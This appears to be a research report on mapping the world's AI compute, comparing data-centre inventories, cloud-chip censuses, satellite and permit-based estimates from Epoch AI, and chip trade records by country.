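The researchers fixed the order in advance rather than taking the highest estimate for each site, which would have favoured estimates that erred upwards. The number of accelerators ranks low in the order, although it is the best of these figures for measuring AI compute. This is because the researchers wanted to estimate total electricity use in megawatts, and a reported power figure is better for that than a chip count.

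### Where the identified capacity is

Xie and colleagues identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts (67%), with the most in Texas (1.9), Virginia (1.8) and Tennessee (1.1).

They also projected capacity for 2030, using companies' published plans. The sites that the rules identified and those still to be built total 391 AI-oriented facilities. These facilities make up 4% of the inventory but 29% of its power capacity, or 48.5 gigawatts. They average about 124 megawatts each, roughly ten times the average for the other facilities. The United States would have 35.3 gigawatts (73%), China 2.5 and the United Kingdom 1.4.

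The four largest campuses account for 10.1 gigawatts, about a fifth of the projected total. The operator of one of them, in Pennsylvania, has not been disclosed. Louisiana would go from almost nothing to 3.8 gigawatts. If a few projects ran late or failed, state figures could change a great deal, though the United States would still be far ahead of every other country.

The sites also use less power than their capacity. The AI-oriented sites used an estimated 57.2 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 6.5 gigawatts, or slightly less than half their capacity. Machines don't always run at full load, and new sites take time to fill. In the model, a site that needs four years to fill counts at a quarter of its eventual load in the year it opens.

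Xie and colleagues give a range of 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours for this estimate. They allow for uncertainty about the sites' power, use and opening dates, but assume that the AI sites were identified correctly. Missing or misclassified sites could cause an error much larger than the few percent in the published range.

Two careful inventories give different estimates for Texas. Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented sites in the state used 5.8 terawatt-hours in 2024. Guidi and colleagues' central estimate for all the hyperscale sites they could measure there is only 4.6 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025. The gap may come partly from AI sites that Guidi and colleagues couldn't measure or that don't belong to hyperscalers, and partly from different assumptions about how heavily the machines run.

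### What missing evidence does to a country map

Xie and colleagues classify a site with no evidence of AI as unresolved. This is more accurate than calling it a non-AI site, and it lets anyone with the full inventory see how much of a country's capacity remains unclassified. The national totals, however, include only AI-oriented sites, so an unresolved site adds nothing to them, just like a site with no accelerators.

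That wouldn't affect the ranking of countries much if operators everywhere disclosed equally often. But suppose two countries each have 40 AI sites of the same size, and there is public evidence for half of the sites in country C but only a tenth of those in country D.

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Actual AI sites | 40 | 40 |
| Share with public evidence | 50% | 10% |
| Confirmed AI sites | 20 | 4 |
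| Estimate if the researcher assumes 30% disclosure in both | 67 | 13 |
| Estimate with each country's own disclosure rate | 40 | 40 |

Treating missing evidence as zero makes country C appear to have five times as many AI sites as the other country. Dividing both countries' counts by the average disclosure rate of 30% gives the right world total of 80 but leaves the five-to-one ratio unchanged. Correcting the ratio requires a separate rate for each country, and researchers don't know those rates.

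The infrastructure rules can identify an AI site even if its owner has never mentioned AI. But they need data on power, racks or cooling, which such an owner may not publish either. Compulsory power reporting would fill some of these gaps if governments released the site records. Satellite images of cooling equipment depend less on disclosure, because a large site needs that equipment.

China is the most important case. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, reports that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and doesn't file the annual reports that American stock-market rules require. It also rents nearly all of its space, so a list of buildings and their owners would give little sign of how much it uses. Several of the largest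 landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most of the original sources are in Chinese.

SemiAnalysis sells a database that tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building. It puts China's capacity for all kinds of computing at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. About 20 gigawatts more in China have planned delivery dates. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, gives much lower figures of 8.5 gigawatts for China and 29.2 for the United States. These figures measure the power that data centres consume, not their capacity, and Everlyn and colleagues report that many Chinese data centres have a lot of empty space.

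The United States therefore has about 2.3 times as much data-centre capacity as China according to SemiAnalysis, and about 3.4 times as much consumption according to IDCA. Xie and colleagues project that it will have 14 times as much AI-oriented capacity as China in 2030.

Some of that difference is probably real. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so AI may take up a smaller share of its data centres. But Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese companies are building and filling AI data centres very quickly despite the controls. A projection of 2.5 gigawatts for 2030 looks low for a country with 20 gigawatts of dated construction plans, and limited public disclosure is a likely reason. The figure is better read as the capacity researchers could identify from public evidence than as an estimate of all the AI capacity China will have.

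## Surveys of the AI chips that cloud providers offer

A cloud company has to tell its customers which chips they can rent and where, even if it says little about its buildings. Researchers can therefore look up the AI chips on offer in each country instead of inferring them from a site's power or cooling. This works for China too, because Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have to show customers the same kind of list as their American competitors.

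### The census of October 2023

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of this kind in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They covered Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which together have most of the world market. They used the companies' websites and ordering screens to list every cloud region as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, named after a nearby city. Customers choose a region when they rent a machine, and the chips on offer vary by region.

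For each region, the researchers recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips. They treated the H100, then the most powerful, and the A100, from 2020, as suitable for training. They considered the V100, from 2017, too slow for training large models but adequate for inference. No provider offered the other two, the H800 and A800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to get around American export limits.

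The census found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the chips.

| Best chip on offer, October 2023 | Countries and territories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or H100 (training) | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| V100 (inference) | 13 | Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Switzerland |
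| None of the five | all others | Finland, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call these groups the "Compute North", the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert". Nine members of the Compute Desert had cloud regions without any of the chips. The United Arab Emirates had three such regions, so even a count of cloud regions would have been a poor guide to where the chips were.

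The chip models also change the comparison between the two largest countries.

| Cloud regions, October 2023 | United States | China | European Union | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 36 | 34 | 90 |
| With any of the chips | 22 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| With A100s | 18 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| With H100s | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

China had more cloud regions than the United States, and more with GPUs, but half as many with A100s and none with H100s. No registry shows this difference. Brazil has the second-most listings in PeeringDB, but the census placed it in the inference group, with V100s in one of its five regions.

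Ten of the 17 countries and territories in the training group, including Germany, India and South Korea, had only one region with A100s and none with H100s. Any of the ten would have dropped out of the group if one provider had stopped offering A100s there.

The census also left out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators, for what the researchers call logistical reasons. This is a serious gap, since they think TPUs are probably a significant fraction of all AI compute. The census would have counted a Google region with thousands of TPUs and no Nvidia GPUs as having no AI chips.

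### Why the best chips were in so few places

American export controls explain much of China's position, because they cover the A100 and H100 but not the V100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten people: five researchers, three employees of large cloud companies and two policy specialists. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips would go into private clusters, since a cloud company that openly offered them would endanger its business with Nvidia. If so, a survey of public clouds would miss them.

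Export controls don't explain why most other countries also had older chips. One possible reason is that new chips reach American regions first and spread from there, since Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution networks at home.

Cloud companies may also have little reason to spread training chips around the world. Few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to an American region without losing much performance. Companies save money by keeping these chips in a few places. Inference is more sensitive to distance, which could explain why V100s were more widely spread than A100s.

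But some customers can't send their data abroad. The interviewees suggested that legal limits and political pressure for "sovereign" computing create demand for training chips in Europe. Japan, France and the United Kingdom, which all have many AI developers, each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s.

If the gap is mainly due to delay, other countries should gradually catch up, but it could last if companies save money by concentrating training in a few places.

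### From a census to automatic queries

The OECD adopted the approach in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and extended it to nine providers. These account for more than 70% of worldwide spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's summary of the paper, *The geography of AI compute*. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* reports that the three added providers are the European companies OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale.

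The working paper uses the 2023 census as its pilot study. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training, four had chips suitable only for inference, and the rest had neither. OODA Loop described the 13 as countries that "currently" host training chips, although the data were about two years old by then.

People collected the data for the census by hand. For the dataset on its OECD.AI website, the OECD uses software that queries each provider's application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' own programs look up and order machines. The process has five steps:

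1. The software requests a list of the provider's cloud regions and of the availability zones in each. An availability zone is the smallest location a customer can choose, and it may contain one or several data centres.
2. For each zone, it requests the types of machine on offer. Each type is a fixed combination of processors, memory and sometimes accelerators, such as a server with eight H100s.
3. It reads the model of accelerator from the description of each machine type.
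4. It matches each model to one of four tiers.
5. It gives the zone the tier of its best chip, then adds up the zones in each country across all providers.

The OECD set the tiers using the chips' documented capabilities and advice from experts.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | training, fine-tuning and inference | A100, H100, H200, B200, B300 |
| 2 | fine-tuning and inference | V100, A10, A30, L4 |
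| 3 | inference only | T4, AWS Inferentia2 |
| 4 | no AI work | Tesla P40, P100, M60 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a smaller set of data. Zones without GPUs form a separate category. The dataset includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it fills the largest gap in the 2023 census.

The OECD gives each zone the highest tier of any chip offered there because it wants to compare the most advanced capability at each location. This makes sense for comparing what kinds of work customers could do there. A Tier 1 chip can do everything a Tier 3 chip can, so adding Tier 3 chips to a Tier 1 zone adds capacity, which the tier doesn't measure, but makes no new kind of work possible.

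The tiers are also broad. Tier 1 includes both the A100, from 2020, and the B300, which is two generations newer. A country can therefore stay in the top tier for years without getting any new chips, while its share of the world's AI compute shrinks.

The OECD runs the queries on a regular schedule but warns against careless comparisons between versions. Its method page lists seven providers: Google, Microsoft, AWS, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei was in the 2023 census but is not yet in this dataset, so China could appear to lose zones only because the list of providers changed. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs.

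Counts of zones and regions aren't comparable either. A region with three zones that all offer H100s counts once in the census and three times in the OECD.AI data, and the provider decides how to divide a region into zones.

### Country results from 2025

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census in 2025 with nine providers, using the same method as before, according to their paper *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). The table below compares the 2023 figures with the 2025 figures reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

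| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| in China | 27 | 22 |
| in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| suitable for training | 17 | 24 |
| suitable for inference only | 13 | 9 |

The number of countries with at least one cloud region offering training chips rose from 17 to 24, as one would expect if chips spread out from the United States after a delay. But this count doesn't measure how many chips each country has, so the United States could have added far more than everyone else.

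The European Union's total more than doubled, and the three added European providers can explain only part of the increase. European companies ran six of the 132 regions with AI chips, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. At least ten of the 16 additional EU regions must therefore belong to American or Chinese companies. Some may have had newly installed GPUs, and others may have had custom chips that the 2023 census did not count.

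China's decline from 27 regions to 22 is harder to explain, since the same three Chinese companies were in both censuses. South America's count also fell. In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s, but in 2025 only Brazil had any AI chips. Companies may have retired old V100s, or the researchers may have stopped counting some older machines. Neither change would necessarily mean these countries had less computing capacity.

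In the census, South Africa was the only African country with AI chips from these providers. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. Going by those counts, Morocco and Egypt would each have about a fifth of South Africa's capacity, but the census recorded none of these providers' AI chips in either country. Some of their data centres may still contain AI chips that belong to local companies, universities or governments.

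Other publications have overstated what the 2025 results measure. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power "essential for advanced AI development". This total is one lower than ITPro's 33, and the description does not account for the nine countries whose chips were suitable only for inference.

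A New York Times report in the NZ Herald also gives 32 countries, and says the United States, China and the European Union host more than half of the world's "most powerful data centres". They have 75 of the 132 regions with AI chips, or 57%, but the census did not measure how powerful those regions were.

### Availability and quantity

The 2025 census counted one more region with AI chips in the European Union than in the United States. Yet according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Both findings can be right because the census counts the places where customers can rent AI chips, while Carnegie compares computing power.

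The OECD.AI data have the same limitation. A zone where a provider offers just one eight-chip H100 server is in Tier 1, as is a zone with 50,000 H100s. The following invented example shows how this affects country totals. It assumes that a V100 has one eighth of an H100's rated speed.

| | Country E | Country F | Country G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability zones | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chips | 8 H100s | 50,000 H100s, all in one zone | 20,000 V100s |
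| Tier 1 zones | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| H100-equivalents | 8 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

Countries E and F have the same number of Tier 1 zones, although country F has 6,250 times as many chips. Country E has a higher share of its zones in Tier 1, another of the OECD's indicators, because country F has three zones without accelerators. Country G comes last on both indicators but has over 300 times as much AI compute as country E.

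Real zones and regions probably also differ a great deal in how many GPUs they have. *SageServe* (2025), a study of how to run language models efficiently in Microsoft's cloud, describes regions that may each have thousands of machines with eight V100, A100 or H100 GPUs apiece. A region with 3,000 such machines would have 24,000 GPUs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said that other regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, or that training even a moderately large model would take too long.

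None of the interviewees would or could say how many chips each region has. Cloud companies treat that number as highly confidential, and their APIs don't reveal it. But the interviewees generally agreed that an American region is likely to have more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere. If so, correcting for quantity would widen the American lead, as Carnegie's comparison also suggests. China might also gain, since its cloud companies may have installed more V100s to make up for the chip's lower speed.

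A machine type on offer isn't always available to rent immediately. When a region has few chips, a handful of customers can take them all, and a new customer may have to wait or use another region. The OECD plans to add data on energy use and data-centre capacity to give a better idea of scale.

### AI chips that the surveys miss

The nine providers in the working paper account for over 70% of all public cloud spending. Their share of AI chips could be higher or lower, and surely varies by country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that KT Cloud and NHN Cloud also offer services in South Korea, and that Oracle has cloud regions in India. None of these three companies is in the OECD.AI data so far. Hawkins and colleagues concede that smaller local providers "may nevertheless make meaningful contributions" to their home markets.

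Companies' private clusters are a larger omission. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention Meta's announcement in early 2024 that it was investing in 340,000 Nvidia H100s and A100s for its own use. Any that Meta installed would not count towards a country's total in a survey of what customers can rent. The same applies to a campus that a cloud company reserves for one AI developer, unless the company also offers the chips to the public.

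These surveys also leave out government and university machines. In the 2023 census, Finland had one cloud region and no GPUs on offer, which put it in the "Compute Desert". But Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The label is correct for public cloud services but badly misleading about Finland's AI compute as a whole.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues don't treat the census as a complete measure of AI compute, since they also discuss LUMI and Meta's chips in the same paper. They expect government projects to remain small next to the big cloud companies in most countries, and note that many of these projects rent capacity from those companies. They also mention a Norwegian rule that requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Such rules could eventually cover private clusters too.

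### Why public cloud services still matter

The researchers study public cloud services mainly because outside users can get access to them. A start-up, university or public agency can rent chips from AWS or Alibaba, but usually can't rent time on a cluster that Meta keeps for itself. For a government that wants to know what local developers could use, eight H100s for rent may be more relevant than 50,000 that only their owner can use.

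This is a good reason to measure availability, but a weaker reason to measure it by country, since many developers can rent chips abroad. Local availability matters most to users whose data can't leave the country or who need very fast responses. The OECD also argues that data centres bring jobs and investment.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues give another reason: companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed much of the most advanced AI in partnership with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This supports studying those three companies, but it doesn't show that the advanced work happens where they offer chips to the public. An AI developer may have a large cluster to itself in a region where other customers can rent only a few chips. The researchers add that companies sometimes turn a private cluster into a public service once it is no longer new, so some chips missing from one survey may appear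 in later ones.

The OECD's third reason is that public cloud services are easier to measure than private clusters or government machines, and anyone with ordinary customer access can repeat the work at little cost. The data should also be reliable within their limits, because customers order machines from the same lists and would quickly notice if a listed chip didn't exist. An API query also shows what is on offer now. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by contrast, says only that AWS and Microsoft "have announced or opened" regions in Malaysia, so it is unclear how much customers can already use.

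A registry is more useful for finding a particular building, though, because cloud companies usually identify a region only by a nearby city. A researcher could use the cloud data to learn that customers can rent H100s near Amsterdam, then use a registry to list buildings that might house them. That list could omit sites that the cloud company owns.

The OECD intended its cloud data to contribute to a wider index of countries' AI policies and resources, which has since been published. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), the OECD.AI Index scores 38 countries, not including China, on "enabling infrastructure", with 2024 as the reference year. If the cloud data feed into that score, a country could raise it by attracting one small zone with H100s, while another country's score would not change if it added 50,000 H100s to an existing Tier 1 zone.

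## Estimates of installed chips from satellite images, permits and trade records

Cloud companies disclose which chips customers can rent in a region, but not how many they have installed. Researchers can estimate the number by working out how much power each data centre can supply to its computers and converting that power into chips, or by tracing chips from the countries that make them to the countries that import them. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of estimate. Its estimates for individual data centres give locations but cover less than half of the world's AI compute, by its own central figure. Trade estimates cover whole countries, but researchers can't tell from them which buildings the chips went to.

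### Finding the sites

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, and the data company Aterio had already reported a data centre called Goodnight. A search for one site can also turn up others, as when the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

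News reports often give only a data centre's city or county, so the researchers search free satellite images for large areas of newly cleared land and compare any buildings there with data centres they already know. They recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, because they resembled the company's data centre in Indiana.

A modern AI data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory from above. Unlike them, it combines cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own rectangular building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out.

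Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent but coarse. They are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits give details that satellite images cannot show. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators usually burn diesel, and many American local governments put the applications online. An application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but some of the largest AI sites have far less backup. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

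When choosing data centres for its database, Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. To make the coverage more global, it also accepts smaller sites outside the United States, so a site too small to include in Texas might qualify in another country. The number of entries per country is therefore no better a measure of AI compute than a registry count.

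### From cooling equipment to power

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat is a guide to the computer's power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

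IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity, not the average over a period such as a year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has evidence of a different value.

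One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in total. A permit document provides a check, because it states how much water the towers can handle: 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

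144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is within 1% of this figure. The comparison tests only the cooling capacity, which must be between the building's IT power and its total power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

For OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six sources on the total power of each building. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were estimates from the cooling equipment or the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. At a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4, that would leave 105 megawatts for computing equipment.

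The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They doubted the figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake that produced a believable number would be much harder to notice.

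### From power to chips

Sometimes a company reveals how many chips a site has. The researchers can then calculate the site's IT power from the chips, which they trust more than a calculation from the cooling equipment. But published chip counts can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized server with 72 B200 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, an industry report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, rather than 50,000 servers containing 3.6 million GPUs.

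For most sites there is no published number, so the researchers infer the type of chip from what its owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For a Microsoft data centre that was running by the second quarter of 2025, they assume B200s. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two generations of TPU. They then use this formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

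The server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead adds 14% for equipment outside the servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two into a single factor of 1.74. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt would need 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, and a 100-megawatt site could run about 57,000 of them.

The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their maximum rated speed for 8-bit calculations, because most leading training runs use 8-bit calculations. For an H100, that speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

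Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed for an H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", which lets the chip skip some calculations. Few training runs use it, so Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure. Anyone who compares one chip's speed with sparsity to another's without it will be wrong by a factor of two.

H100-equivalents also measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference, which means running a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the American export limits of the time, with low calculating speed but very fast access to memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. China's total in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how much inference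 its chips can do.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Nobody has published the number of chips there, so Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated it, mainly from satellite images, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The rooftops in the west and south zones have many cooling towers, but in the north zone one building has only three and another has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so the northern buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone and estimated a total of 286 megawatts of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other two zones.

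A finished building may still be empty, so they also looked for signs of activity. Some satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan appears with coloured "ghosts" around it. They saw these ghosts on several buildings, which showed that the fans there were spinning. One image also seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed cars parked in front of a building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

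Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases its timeline for the fourth on a local government announcement that the developers had filed completion papers around 23 September. It allows three more months to install the servers.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
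| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |

The total for all four buildings is 216 megawatts rather than 286 because the researchers assumed that some racks were empty. They used the reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole Horinger development zone. This assumption is one of the weaker steps, since Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average. If every rack were full, the estimate of AI compute would be about a third higher.

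To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips were installed four months after they were sold. They concluded that the three running buildings have about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs provide nearly all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 chips. Cottier and Bye checked the central estimate against Huawei's production and found that the campus would have used about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That is plausible, but so is half as many chips. The interval is still narrow enough to show that Horinger has much less AI compute than the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% as much on the central estimates, and even the top of its range is about an eighth of Colossus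 2's central estimate.

Horinger also shows why megawatts alone aren't enough to compare countries. The site has 170 megawatts and provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 690 at a site full of H100s. At the same IT power, an American site with H100s would have about 45% more AI compute than a Chinese site with Huawei's chips. The gap would be larger with newer Nvidia chips.

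### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. So if its figure for a site is 100 megawatts, there is about an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

This accuracy is based on only a few checks. The researchers know the true cooling capacity at only two sites, and the model was almost exactly right at both. At other sites, they used other estimates as reference values, such as those based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of these values. But they had adjusted the model partly to fit the reference values, so its errors at new sites could be larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as low as half the model's prediction or as high as twice it, depending on how the operator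 runs the unit.

The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. The type of chip and the share of racks in use add further uncertainty, which is partly why the range for Horinger is so wide.

In a country with many sites, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. They do not cancel out in a country with one large site, or when they affect every site in the same way, as they would if a whole country's racks were emptier than the researchers assumed. But even an error of 40% is small compared with the differences in size between sites.

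Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Forecasts based on permits and company plans are less certain than estimates of what already exists. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but Cottier and Bye's comparison implies that it had about 1.1 million a year later. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

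### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

When Epoch AI launched the database, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received worldwide, a share it put at about 15%. The 13 sites equal less than 1% of the number of US facilities listed in PeeringDB.

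Coverage has grown since then, to 44% in September 2026, with 86 sites, and 46% on 3 December. The 90% interval for the December figure is 30% to 79%. It is this wide partly because coverage is a ratio of two estimates:

coverage = AI compute at the sites in the database ÷ AI compute of all chips in use

The denominator comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset of the accelerators that the main chip designers have sold. Few of these companies publish how many they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue, splits it among the chips on sale at the time, and divides each share by that chip's estimated price. For example, analysts' figures show that Nvidia earned about $12 billion from the H20 in 2024, at about $12,000 per chip, which implies that it sold about a million.

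Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the larger totals. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold, outside China, four million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and six million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so it amounts to three million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. The Hopper estimate is close to Huang's figure, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% lower, possibly because the researchers assigned too much revenue to the older chips or assumed too high a price for the new ones.

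The figures for other companies are less direct. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so the researchers estimate its spending on TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, its supplier, and their price from the cost of making them. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts. If any of these totals is too low, the database's coverage will look better than it is.

The database also has to grow as more chips are sold, to keep covering the same share of them. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Because the newer chips are faster, the total AI computing power shipped doubled, to two million H100-equivalents.

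Many sites below 100 megawatts never make the news, and their chips could add up to a significant share of the total. Registries could be more useful for finding these sites than for finding giant campuses, which are hard to miss. A 20-megawatt hall in a colocation building has little chance of appearing in Epoch AI's database, but the building may well be in PeeringDB or Data Center Map.

The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. Yet one of these buildings can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

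Rules on publishing permits differ between local governments within the United States, and even more between countries. Where governments do not publish them, researchers can still see a finished building in satellite images, but they know much less about what its owner plans to build next.

These gaps probably vary in size between countries, and most of the sites in the database are American. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's AI compute, and the database includes 60% of that but only 20% of what other countries have. The database would then contain 42 units of American compute and 6 units from elsewhere, out of a world total of 100. Its overall coverage would be 48%, close to the real figure, but the American share would appear to be 88%. Adding up the sites in each country is therefore a poor way to compare countries, even though each site's estimate may be fairly good.

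Before it began using satellite images, Epoch AI compiled a list of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, mostly from press reports and company statements. The list covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the capacity it listed was in the United States and 15% was in China. Epoch AI last updated the list in March 2026, so these shares are mainly of historical interest.

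Federal Reserve economists used the list a month before that last update in a research note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). In their charts, they treated the Chinese total as a minimum and left China out of the projections to 2030, because they had so little information about its plans.

### Following chips across borders

Trade records make it possible to estimate a country's chips without finding any buildings. The basic calculation is simple:

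chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

Exports here include chips that a country imports and then sells abroad. The calculation counts chips equally whether they are in a private campus, a rented hall or a university. Customs offices record a shipment even if the building that receives it has no visible fans or registry entry.

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a dataset of AI chip imports that combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

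The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Import records alone would miss these, because a Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to Horinger never crosses a border. The Chinese figure therefore depends partly on production estimates, which are less certain for Huawei than for Nvidia.

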